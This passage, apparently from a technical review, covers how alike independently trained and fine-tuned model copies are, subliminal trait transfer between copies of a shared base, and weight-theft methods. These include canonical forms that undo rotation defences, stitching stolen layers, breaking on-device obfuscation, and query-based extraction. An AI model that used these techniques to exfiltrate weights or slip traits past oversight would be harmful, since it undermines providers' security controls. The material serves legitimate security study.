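| The signals used to predict brain activity | 0.860 |
| The predictions | 0.934 |

The last figure is a correlation and the others are cosine similarities. A model in which random differences between layers average out in deeper layers doesn't explain the pattern. It predicted an agreement of 0.82 to 0.87 by the eighth layer, but the measured value was 0.43 to 0.54.

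Someone who has one of these adapters can predict most of the effect of an adapter trained from another seed, but knows almost nothing about its weights. So weights and behaviour can reveal little about each other. Changing only the adapter's seed would probably do very little for the car seller, who needs copies that make different mistakes.

### Updates that also differ in their data

Customers' copies usually differ in more than their seeds, because each customer supplies private data. The independence argument applies here too. If customers A and B have independent data and seeds, A's update reveals nothing about B's beyond what the base model and fine-tuning recipe already reveal. For example, an address that appears only in B's training data can't be worked out from A's copy.

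Copies may still learn much the same thing if customers' data have a lot in common. Ying and colleagues, for example, used a model to predict the brain activity of four people who watched the same television series and films. When they trained an adapter on three people and fitted only the final prediction step to the fourth, accuracy for the fourth person improved 97% as much as it did for people whose data had trained the adapter. Giving each person a separate adapter brought no benefit.

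Reducing the overlap in films and episodes between two models' training data from 99.3% to 44.1% changed the correlation between their errors by only 0.00006. This case is favourable to an observer because the four people saw the same material and their brains respond in broadly similar ways. A copy fine-tuned on a firm's contracts and another fine-tuned on a hospital's records would have less in common.

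The recovery experiments of Horwitz and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how similar updates are in practice. If n updates have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of c, the squared length of their average, relative to that of a single update, is

1/n + (1 − 1/n)c.

The errors behind the earlier table imply a c of about 0.05 for the vision transformers and for the Stable Diffusion copies. For Mistral-7B, they imply about 0.17 for training on conversations and 0.02 for training on preferences. Even at 0.17, predicting one update as a fraction of another would reduce the squared error by only about 3%. These estimates of similarity are rough because they assume the updates have equal lengths and use errors averaged across layers. They also apply to LoRA updates, which include a random factor, so the copies could behave much more alike than the estimates suggest.

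### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared base also lets one copy pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's.

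The theorem that Cloud and colleagues offered as an explanation rests on a short calculation. Suppose that the teacher's weights are W₀ + δ, where δ is a small update, and that the student starts at W₀. Let J be the table of derivatives that shows how the outputs for some input change with each weight at W₀. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

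s = η Jᵀ(Jδ),

where η is the size of the step. The dot product of this change with the teacher's update is

s · δ = η ‖Jδ‖²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the input, the student's first step has no component that points away from the teacher's update. If the teacher got its update from a small gradient step that made it better at some task, the student's step will also improve its performance on that task, or at worst leave it unchanged, to a first approximation.

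This guarantee depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. A student that starts from different weights has a different table of derivatives, J′, and its outputs differ from the teacher's by a different amount, g. Its step is η J′ᵀg, and its dot product with δ is η g · (J′δ), which can be positive or negative. Most of g may also reflect differences between the two base models that are unrelated to the trait.

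The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee continued alignment over a full training run once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested many steps with a small classifier of handwritten digits, which had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten outputs. The student started from the same initialisation and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

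Over 100 repetitions, the student averaged 55% accuracy on real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on a digit or a label. The gradient for matching the extra outputs and the gradient for classifying digits pointed slightly the same way in 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. This very slight alignment, sustained over many steps, caused the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

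*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to this kind of network. It shows that the number of extra outputs limits how much can pass to the student, because the signal must go through a matrix whose rank cannot exceed that number. It also calls the shared initialisation a strict prerequisite.

### Whether the shared start is necessary

Cloud and colleagues found that traits largely did not pass between models with separate initialisations, which fits the theorem. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is required because the teacher works much like a random network when it produces the numbers, so only a student with the same internal structure could recover the preference from them.

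Later experiments show that this claim is too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested pairs of small language models that shared only part of their training. Some came from the suite of sibling models that van der Wal and colleagues released. The table shows the share of students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any comparison student did. The last column gives the median increase in that probability among these successful students, in percentage points.

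| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same base model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initialisation, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different initialisation, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
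| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row, and between models of different sizes and architectures. Tang and colleagues used statistical tests to rule out chance. But transfer was usually much weaker than between copies of one base model, though exceptions include a 61-point increase between two Pythia models that shared neither initialisation nor data order. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required long training that made the student worse at ordinary text. The last column leaves out the students that did not succeed.

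A shared random initialisation explains only part of the advantage. When two Pythia models started from the same random weights but saw the data in a different order, the median increase fell from 35.3 points to 6.0. In the OLMo models, sharing an initialisation helped no more than sharing data. Strong transfer seems to depend on sharing the trained base model, as customers' copies do.

Tang and colleagues also found that a set of models in the released suite, which were supposed to differ only in initialisation, shared the same initialisation seed. They had to train two new models for the comparison.

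Some of the transfer between different models probably uses information that any model could pick up. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Between copies of the same base, the random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. If a preference shows up in how often a teacher writes certain numbers, its transfer need not depend on the two models having matching weights.

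The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for the next token instead of its text. These include probabilities for animal names, even where the text mentions no animal. In a related experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from training. Transfer between copies of the same base model then fell sharply, and transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished.

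Transfer also depends on the type of fine-tuning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also varied with the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in its training, but in 13% with no instructions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three language models, and none with plain gradient descent.

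Both limits depended on the experimental set-up, since Tang and colleagues produced transfer in a small Pythia model using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, then adjusted the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank. The peak at intermediate ranks disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With about 26,000 lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 update named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student, which would have needed far more data to acquire the preference. They also found weak transfer between different base models.

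Copies made with low-rank updates to a shared base are therefore especially likely to pick up traits from one another's output. But the brain-activity adapters show that acquiring a trait does not reveal the weights behind it.

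## Whether stolen pieces of different copies can be combined

If a provider worries that a thief will copy a large model piece by piece, it can change the weights regularly or give each server or user a different set. The stolen pieces then come from different copies.

### Changing the weights but not the model

Applying a symmetry takes less computation than any other way to make a different copy. In each period t, the provider picks a new symmetry gₜ at random and runs the model with the weights Wₜ = gₜ(W). Every version gives the same answers, so customers notice no difference. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, trace this idea to Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who described it in a December 2023 document called "Gauge transformations for securing model inference". In physics, a gauge transformation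 is a change in the description of a system that leaves everything measurable the same.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) suggests regularly reordering a transformer's neurons, attention heads and activation dimensions (the signals that pass from layer to layer). It acknowledges that a thief could get around this by putting each version into a canonical order before copying part of it, though Redwood Research thought this might be hard to do unnoticed. That year, a commenter on an online forum proposed running different equivalent versions on different servers. The commenter favoured continuous symmetries, such as rotations, because an attacker might find them harder to undo than a reordering.

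Applying a rotation takes very little computation. Rotating the value and output matrices of every attention head in a model the size of Llama-7B takes about 3 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, roughly what the model needs to produce 20 tokens. (The value and output matrices determine what a head passes on once it has decided which positions to draw on.)

### A canonical form for rotated weights

In each new period, the provider can apply the change of basis for attention heads with a new invertible matrix M. The query matrix W_Q becomes W_Q M and the key matrix W_K becomes W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ, so the product W_Q W_Kᵀ stays the same. W_Q and W_K each have a row for every input signal and a column for every dimension of the head. The table shows a head with two inputs and two dimensions. Between the two periods, the provider rotates the rows of both matrices by 90 degrees, using the M with rows (0, −1)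 and (1, 0).

| Version | Rows of W_Q | Rows of W_K | Rows of W_Q W_Kᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (2, −2), (0, 1) | (4, 0), (0, 1) |
| Period 2 | (0, −2), (1, −1) | (−2, −2), (1, 0) | (4, 0), (0, 1) |
| W_Q from period 1, W_K from period 2 | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (−2, −2), (1, 0) | (−4, 2), (−4, 1) |
| Canonical form | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (4, 0), (0, 1) |

The third row shows why the defence might work: the two matrices come from different periods, and their product is wrong in every entry except one. The last row shows how to defeat it. A singular value decomposition splits the product into patterns and their strengths,

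W_Q W_Kᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ,

where the columns of U and V are the patterns' directions and Σ holds their strengths on its diagonal. One canonical form is then

W_Q* = U Σ^½ and W_K* = V Σ^½.

In the example, U and V leave everything in place and the strengths are 4 and 1, so both canonical matrices have 2 and 1 on the diagonal. The matrices from either period give this same result, because M cancels in their product.

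The signs need a rule, because reversing those of a column of U and the matching column of V gives another valid decomposition. *CORAM* (2026), a method for merging models, flips each pair together where needed to agree with a reference model. Equal strengths also need a rule, because their directions are not unique. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but when two strengths are close, a small error in the weights can change their directions greatly.

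A theorem in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states that if two plain attention layers compute the same function, they differ only in the order of their heads and in invertible changes of basis within each head. The theorem requires the matrices to have full rank and the heads' query–key products to differ from one another. Both conditions almost always hold. The query–key products therefore identify the layer's query and key weights completely, apart from the order of the heads.

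### How much a provider can change

Most current language models leave the provider less freedom than this because they use rotary position embedding. The product becomes W_Q R(τ) W_Kᵀ, where τ is the distance between two positions in the text and R(τ) rotates the head's dimensions in pairs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which changes preserve the attention scores. If the provider multiplies the queries by one matrix and the keys by another, the scores at distance zero stay the same only if one matrix undoes the other. The scores at all other distances stay the same only if the matrices also commute with every R(τ). The provider can then choose only one angle and one scaling factor for each pair of dimensions.

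A head with 128 dimensions therefore has 128 free numbers instead of 128² = 16,384. Many models also let several query heads share one set of keys, so their symmetries are not independent. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), a layer with G groups of heads and D dimensions per head has G·D free numbers, compared with H·D² for plain attention with H heads. For 32 heads of 128 dimensions in 8 groups, this is 1,024 instead of 524,288.

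Undoing these smaller changes requires a different canonical form. A rule for each pair of dimensions in the rotary embedding is enough, such as scaling the pair's query and key columns to equal length and rotating them until a chosen weight is zero. The factors U Σ^½ and V Σ^½ would not work in such a model, because they generally mix dimensions from different pairs.

The rotary embedding does not affect the value and output matrices, so the provider can still change their basis freely. *GaugeQuant* (2026) confirms this and explains why the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a Llama-7B block, do not allow rotations. Their activation function acts on each unit separately, so mixing the units before applying it gives a different result from mixing them afterward. The provider can reorder these units and rescale some of their weights, but someone who has the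 whole layer can undo both changes by converting every unit to a standard scale and sorting the units by a fixed property.

Each of these changes is also confined to a small part of the network. If a thief copies an attention head's query and key matrices in the same period, the pair gives the right attention scores and works with the rest of the model from any other period. In Llama-7B, the pair takes up about 2 megabytes. The provider's rotation therefore hinders only a thief who copies smaller fragments or copies the two matrices in different periods.

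Reordering the activation dimensions is different, because all the layers share them. Layers copied in different periods would then take their inputs in different orders. For a model with 4,096 such dimensions, specifying the order takes about 43,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. The reordering also moves the rows and columns of the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, but its singular values stay the same. An observer would need to find this order as well, but only once for each period, since it applies to the whole model.

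### Tests on a language model

Brown and colleagues conclude that rotating the weights fails as a defence on its own. Without a canonical form, they argue, combining a very large number of small fragments would cost a thief nearly as much as training the model again. A canonical form removes this obstacle because parts of the canonical matrices from different periods fit together.

They tested how easily a canonicalised layer could be made to work again. They took one layer from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, and inserted it into the smaller and weaker Qwen2.5-0.5B. They froze everything else and trained only the matrices connecting the layer to its new surroundings. Performance recovered within tens of training steps, including the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They made much less progress when they canonicalised every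 layer and tried to relearn the whole model at once.

This second result gives a provider less reassurance than it seems to. Brown and colleagues' canonical form multiplies the rotated matrices by U and V, and they point out that the result still depends on the rotation, so the attacker has to learn the missing rotations by training. Factors taken directly from the decomposition do not depend on the rotation. In plain attention they reproduce the original scores exactly, so the attacker has nothing to relearn. The difficulty with the whole model may therefore come from the choice of canonical form rather than from the defence.

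Brown and colleagues also tried adding noise to the weights, with most of it concentrated in a few large values. The noise raised the reconstruction error of singular value decomposition and another common decomposition by nearly 50%, and reduced the MMLU score by 6%. They think a sophisticated attacker could easily filter out this noise. Changing the noise every period would not help much either, because an attacker could average several versions, which partly cancels independent noise and leaves the underlying weights unchanged.

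Scaling has the same weakness as rotation. A provider can make further training harder by making one layer's weights very large and the next layer's very small, without changing the network's output. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) calls this defence "trivially broken", because anyone can measure the size of each layer's weights and restore the balance.

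### Disguises that change every few rounds

Researchers have studied a similar problem in more detail for models that run on customers' devices. A small secure area of the device's processor does the lighter calculations, and a faster but unprotected graphics processor does the heavy multiplications with disguised weights. For example, the secure area can reorder and rescale the columns of a weight table W before sending it to the graphics processor, then reverse both changes in the result. It picks new random changes every few rounds, so the device's owner sees many different versions of the same table.

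Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that several published schemes of this kind combine the same four changes: reordering the columns, rescaling them, adding large values in a few places, and adding a low-rank table. They broke the whole family with one attack, which aligns the different versions, combines them to identify what the secure area added, and then trains briefly on answers from the protected model. The resulting copies behaved much like the original.

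The attack relies on the protected model being a fine-tuned copy of a public one. A column keeps its direction when someone rescales it, and it keeps its weights when someone moves it. Each column therefore still resembles its counterpart in the public base model, as *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) also explains. A scheme called ArrowCloak tries to hide this resemblance by replacing column wᵢ with

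pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are random numbers and v is a vector that all the columns share. Everything it adds lies along v, so in a column of 4,096 weights, 4,095 directions still show the original column apart from its scale.

Zhou and colleagues suggest mixing the rows and columns with each other instead. Their attack did no better on average against this stronger disguise than an attack that uses only the model's answers. They tested only the original attack, without adapting it to the new disguise, and do not claim the disguise is secure in general.

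The same idea applies if a provider both fine-tunes and rotates each customer's copy. The canonical forms would no longer be identical, but the copies would still be close enough to the base model that they could all be aligned to it.

### Rotated, fine-tuned and separately trained copies

Rotated copies have a common canonical form because they compute the same function. Sibling runs usually compute different functions, as in *PolyPythias*, so they have no exact common form. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much siblings' next-token predictions differed during training. The predictions first grew more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but smaller ones never did. Even the larger siblings would have an exact common form only if their predictions matched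 exactly on every input.

The table compares the three ways of making a different copy. The compute figures are estimates for a model the size of Llama-7B, using the usual rule of six arithmetic operations per weight per training token.

| | Rotated copy | Fine-tuned copy | Separately trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each new copy | 3 × 10¹¹ operations | 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, for 10 million tokens | 8 × 10²² operations, for 2 trillion tokens |
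| Function | The same | Changed by fine-tuning | Different |
| Common canonical form | Exact | Approximate, with the units already in the same order | None that is exact |
| Whole layers from different copies | Fit, unless the provider also changes the activation dimensions | Probably fit, with a mixture of updates | Fit after training a small layer between them |
| Parts of a layer from different copies | Fit once they are in canonical form | Fit approximately | No demonstrated method |

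Fine-tuning gives little protection against this kind of theft because the copies' weights are so close to the base model's. A thief who took each layer from a different customer's copy would have the base model with various small updates. This might be a poor substitute for any one customer's model but would probably still be a good language model.

Separate training runs give much better protection, but each costs about 200,000 times as much as fine-tuning on 10 million tokens. A provider who wanted new weights every week would have to pay for 52 full training runs a year.

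### Joining whole layers from separate runs

Even separate runs may not protect whole layers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, took the first layers of one trained network and attached them to the last layers of another. They froze both parts and trained only a small layer between them, called the stitch. For networks A and B joined after layer ℓ, the method looks for the stitch s that gives the lowest error in

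A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ B_{≤ℓ}.

An image passes through B's first ℓ layers, then the stitch, then the rest of A. The stitch replaces the signals at each position in the image (in convolutional networks) or at each token (in transformers) with linear combinations of those signals. It can reorder, rescale and mix signals, but it cannot do much new processing.

Bansal and colleagues tested several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, including networks of different depths and widths and a vision transformer, with two random starts for each. Networks with different random starts could be joined at any of the layers tested, with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error. The result was similar when the two networks had learned from separate sets of images. As a control, the researchers attached the first layers of an untrained network. The error was high, especially with many untrained layers, so the stitch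 was not simply learning the task by itself.

Joining pieces of two networks without a stitch fails even if the networks are identical apart from the order of their units. Adding a stitch makes the join work for ordinary ResNets, which researchers could average only after making them much wider. This is because stitching needs only the signals to contain similar information, while averaging needs the weights to be compatible. A stitch can also mix several of B's units to recover one of A's, which helps where groups of units match but individual units do not, as in *Convergent Learning*.

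Bansal and colleagues also improved a network by replacing its first layers with those of a better one, trained on more images. In a further test on ImageNet, they joined a network trained on labelled images to networks that had learned most of their features without labels. Joining them added at most about 5 percentage points of error.

Stitching also works on language models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) joined models of different sizes from the same family, using stitches trained on general internet text. The stitches could then transfer tools for reading or steering internal signals from one model to the other, in some cases without further training. *KLAS* (2026) joined the 1-billion- and 3-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2 at layers where their next-token predictions were most alike. This worked better than joining them at fixed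 points.

The *KLAS* experiment is weaker evidence that layers from separate runs fit together, because the joined models went through ten rounds of fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues had found that full fine-tuning can hide the difference between a trained network and a random one. The two Llama 3.2 models also lacked separate random starts, because Meta derived both from the same larger model.

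A thief with the first half of one sibling and the second half of another may therefore be able to build a working model. In a transformer with signals of width 4,096, a stitch has about 16.8 million weights, or about a quarter of a percent of a 7-billion-weight model. Training the stitch would take some data and computing power, but far less than training the model itself.

Joining many fragments may be harder than joining two. Bansal and colleagues joined two networks at one place at a time, so they did not measure how quickly errors build up when every layer comes from a different copy. A model with 32 blocks would need 31 stitching layers, with about 520 million weights in total, or 8% of the model. Each stitching layer would have to correct for the errors of those before it.

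### Parts smaller than a layer

Bansal and colleagues suggest that stitching could also combine parts of layers, but leave this to future work. Together, the parts may not do everything the layer needs to do. Suppose siblings were exact rearrangements of each other, and a thief had a random half of the units from A's layer and a random half from B's. On average, a quarter of the units would be missing from both halves, and another quarter would be in both. Real siblings are less alike than this, so more would probably be missing.

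The weights inside a unit are even harder to combine. Each incoming weight connects to a particular unit in the previous layer, so the thief has to know the order of the units in both layers to place it correctly. Even with the right order, the weights of siblings are too different to replace one another. Relative to the squared length of the missing weights, filling the gaps in B with A's weights gives a squared error of 2(1 − c), where c is the cosine similarity, and leaving them at zero gives an error of 1. The first error follows from the same formula as the distance between two updates. The table uses the similarities calculated from Ito and colleagues' experiments and the estimate for lightly fine-tuned copies.

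| Relationship between A and B | Similarity c | Error with A's weights | Error with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained VGG11 or ResNet20 | 0.13 | 1.74 | 1 |
| Separately trained fully connected networks, MNIST | 0.36 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned copies of one base model | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 |

By this measure, copying A's weights into the gaps in B is worse than leaving the gaps empty when the networks were trained separately, but it restores almost everything when they are fine-tuned copies. The figures don't directly measure accuracy, since some weights affect it much more than others.

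### Using one complete network to fill the gaps in another

No published method appears to take all of A and fill in the missing weights of a sibling B. If one of B's layers is missing, a thief who only wants a working model could more simply put A's corresponding layer in its place, with a stitch on either side. Bansal and colleagues mention inserting middle layers as a possible use of their method. The substitute layer would not reveal B's original weights.

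The closest published results concern networks that share a base model. In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), Zhang, Gong and colleagues studied fine-tuned image classifiers that keep some weights in a secure area and expose the rest. The schemes they tested hide different parts, such as the last layer, the first four layers, the largest 1% of the weights, or a random 20% of the layers. The attacker also has the public base model and can collect the protected model's answers to a set of inputs less than 1% the size of the training set.

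The attacker's copy was 4.24 times as accurate when the whole model was exposed as when it was all hidden. Exposing only part of the model still made the copy 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate, which is 85% to 90% of the gain from exposing all of it. The hidden weights did little to protect the model because fine-tuning had spread the private information through the whole network, and the attacker could make up for the missing part with public weights and a few answers.

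Their solution is to decide before training which weights to hide. The developer keeps the public base model unchanged, trains small additional parts on the private data, and hides only those parts. In their tests, this protected the model as effectively as hiding all of it, with less than a tenth of the added computation. The exposed weights are already public, so a thief would learn nothing new by combining them.

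Methods that learn from collections of networks do not supply the missing weights for siblings either. The system in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) compresses a network's weights into a short description and can turn descriptions back into weights. It produces new networks by sampling descriptions close to those of existing networks. The method needs complete networks to start from, and nothing forces the new weights to match the fragments of B that a thief already has.

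### Keeping the coordinates secret

A rotation can also stop someone from moving an update between copies. Choi (2026), in *Secret Coordinates*, considers a developer who wants to publish a model's weights but make them harder for others to edit. Before publishing the weights, the developer applies a random symmetry to them, which acts as a secret key. The model works as before, but edits that are simple in the original coordinates become complicated in the published ones.

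Choi proves this for a network with two linear layers, y = W₂W₁x, and d hidden features. The developer picks a random rotation R and publishes RW₁ and W₂Rᵀ, whose product is the same. A simple edit strengthens or weakens each hidden feature separately:

y = W₂(I + D)W₁x,

where D is zero except on its diagonal. In the published coordinates, the same edit is RDRᵀ, which usually has non-zero values everywhere. If the entries of D add up to zero, then on average only a share

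2 / (d + 2)

of the edit's squared size remains on the diagonal.

With two features, D might have 1 and −1 on its diagonal. After a rotation by an angle φ, the diagonal entries are cos 2φ and −cos 2φ. At 45 degrees both entries are zero, and over all angles the diagonal holds on average half of the edit's squared size, as the formula predicts. With 4,096 features, the share is about 0.05%. Someone without the key who can only strengthen or weaken individual features can therefore reproduce almost none of the edit.

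The proof follows from how each new diagonal entry arises. It is an average of the old entries sₐ, weighted by the squares of one row of R:

Σₐ sₐRᵢₐ².

For a random rotation, the average of Rᵢₐ⁴ is 3/(d(d + 2)), and the average of Rᵢₐ²Rᵢ_b² for two different features a and b is 1/(d(d + 2)). When the sₐ sum to zero, the average square of each new entry is 2/(d(d + 2)) times the squared size of D. Summing these averages over the d entries gives the result. If the sₐ don't sum to zero, the edit also strengthens or weakens all the features together, and rotation doesn't change that part.

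The protection applies only to simple edits of this kind. Choi sums it up as "secret coordinates break locality, not rank". If a low-rank update is UVᵀ, a change of basis by invertible matrices S and T turns it into

S(UVᵀ)T⁻¹ = (SU)(T⁻ᵀV)ᵀ,

which has the same rank. Someone using LoRA can therefore learn an equally small update directly in the published coordinates, without ever finding the key.

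Choi also lists canonicalisation as an attack, including alignment with a public reference model. If a provider gives every customer a differently rotated copy, an update taken from copy A will not work when simply added to copy B. But someone who has both copies in full can work out how their coordinates are related and convert the update. Real networks also allow fewer rotations than Choi's linear example. An activation function such as ReLU prevents free rotation of the hidden units, and attention heads generally cannot be mixed because each has its own pattern of attention.

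## Whether holding one copy helps to rebuild or attack another through queries

An attacker who cannot copy any of B's weights may still be able to send B inputs and record its answers. A car owner can do this with the classifier in their own car, and anyone with an account can do it with a commercial language model. Having all of A's weights might reduce the number of queries the attacker needs to rebuild B, or help them find inputs that B gets wrong.

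### Why answers can determine weights

For many ReLU networks, knowing the output for every input determines the parameters, except for the order and scaling of the hidden units. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that two networks with equal layer sizes differ only in these ways if they meet certain geometric conditions and give the same outputs throughout some region of inputs.

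Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that any network architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of weight settings that the network's function determines up to permutation and scaling. These conditions cover nearly every architecture. Because the set is open, any small enough change to one of these settings gives another setting in the set.

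The scaling symmetry removes one degree of freedom for each hidden unit, so the number of independent ways the function can vary is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 54,465 weights and 128 hidden units, so its function can vary in 54,337 ways. In principle, its answers can reveal almost every number in it.

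The theorem doesn't establish how large the open set is, or whether training ends inside it. Grillo and Montúfar also construct another open set of weight settings in which the function doesn't determine all the weights, even though removing any units would change what the network can compute. This can happen if a later unit is off whenever an earlier one is on. Small changes to the weight between them then don't affect the output, although both units may be necessary. A real attacker also gets only finitely many answers, a case that *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) defines separately.

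### Finding weights from the bends in a function

The attack by Jagielski and colleagues uses the points where a ReLU unit switches on or off. The two-unit network from the beginning shows how it works. Its output consists of three straight pieces:

- y = 15 − 5x, for x below 0.5;
- y = 12 + x, for x between 0.5 and 3;
- y = 6x − 3, for x above 3.

The line bends at 0.5 and at 3, where the two units switch. The slope rises by 6 at the first bend and by 5 at the second. Each rise is the size of a unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight, here 2 × 3 and 1 × 5.

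A bend doesn't show on which side the unit is active. The slope at the far left settles this. It would be 0, −5, −6 or −11 for the four possible combinations, and the observed −5 means that the unit at 0.5 is off there and the unit at 3 is on. The attacker can now write

y = 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 5·ReLU(3 − x),

which is the original network with its first unit rescaled.

To locate a bend quickly, the attacker measures the slope at both ends of an interval and calculates where the lines extended from each end would meet. Between 0 and 2, the lines meet at x = 0.5 with y = 12.5, and a query there confirms the value. Between 0 and 4, they would meet at about x = 1.64 with y = 6.8, but the network returns 13.6, so the interval must contain more than one bend.

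When the network has many inputs, the attacker measures how the slope along each input changes at the bend. If the unit's incoming weights are w and its outgoing weight is v, crossing the bend changes the slopes by v·w, up to sign, so these changes are proportional to the incoming weights. Once the attacker has the hidden layer, they can find the output layer by ordinary least squares.

Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with one hidden layer this way. For 12,500 weights, the attack took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. For 100,000 weights, it took about 1.2 million queries, and the labels differed on two images. Adding training to correct errors extended the method to 400,000 weights, with 99.3% agreement. The attack used about 12 queries per weight at every size. It requires the network's raw scores at high numerical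 precision, and the network must have more inputs than hidden units.

### How far exact extraction reaches

Deeper networks are harder to recover because a bend may come from any layer, the attacker controls a deep unit's inputs only indirectly, and small errors in one layer cause larger ones in the next. Current methods therefore work through the layers in order, as *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes. The attacker recovers the whole first hidden layer, calculates its outputs for any input, and treats these as known inputs to the second.

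According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), a successor to Jagielski's attack needed 100 times fewer queries, but in deep networks it was still hard to work out on which side each unit is active. Later researchers found faster ways to do this and extended the approach to other activation functions, convolutional networks, and services that return only a label, where the attacker studies the boundaries between labels instead of slopes.

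Some units hardly ever switch, so they produce no bend for the attacker to find. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) reports such units in networks trained on digits and clothing images. The number of random queries needed to switch them could grow exponentially with depth. If the attacker misses these units, errors also appear in later layers, even with perfect arithmetic. The paper proposes a method that handles them.

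Practical results still depend a good deal on the architecture. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their program help that a real attacker would lack, including the target's internal signals and weights. In their largest network, it still recovered none of the ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer. A ReLU unit that is off passes nothing on, which hides the weights that lead from it. With Leaky ReLU, which lets through a little of a negative signal, the program recovered 51 to 57 units in that layer.

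In November 2026, Wu and colleagues attacked networks with at most 54,465 weights, and their attack covered only the first layer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of weights. Even if a method for small ReLU networks worked on a transformer, recovering 7 billion weights at 12 queries per weight would take 84 billion queries.

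### The last layer of commercial language models

Attackers can recover one part of a large language model much more easily. The model's last step multiplies a list of h numbers by a table W to give a score for each token in the vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of W's h columns, and h is much smaller than the vocabulary, which may have tens of thousands of tokens. Once an attacker has collected h independent lists, each new one is a combination of those already seen. The attacker can then find h by counting the independent lists, and can use them to recover W up to a change of basis.

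Carlini and colleagues used this on commercial models in *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered the whole final table of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that h was 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered h for GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its table would cost under $2,000.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains what stays hidden. Language models usually rescale the final list to a fixed length, which lets the attacker narrow the unknown change of basis down to a rotation. No query can reveal the rotation, because for any rotation O and final list g,

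(WOᵀ)(Og) = Wg.

A related copy could help here. If B is a lightly fine-tuned copy of a public base model, its final table is close to the base's, so the attacker can look for the rotation that best aligns the two. A sibling trained separately wouldn't reveal B's rotation, because the coordinates of its internal signals are unrelated to B's.

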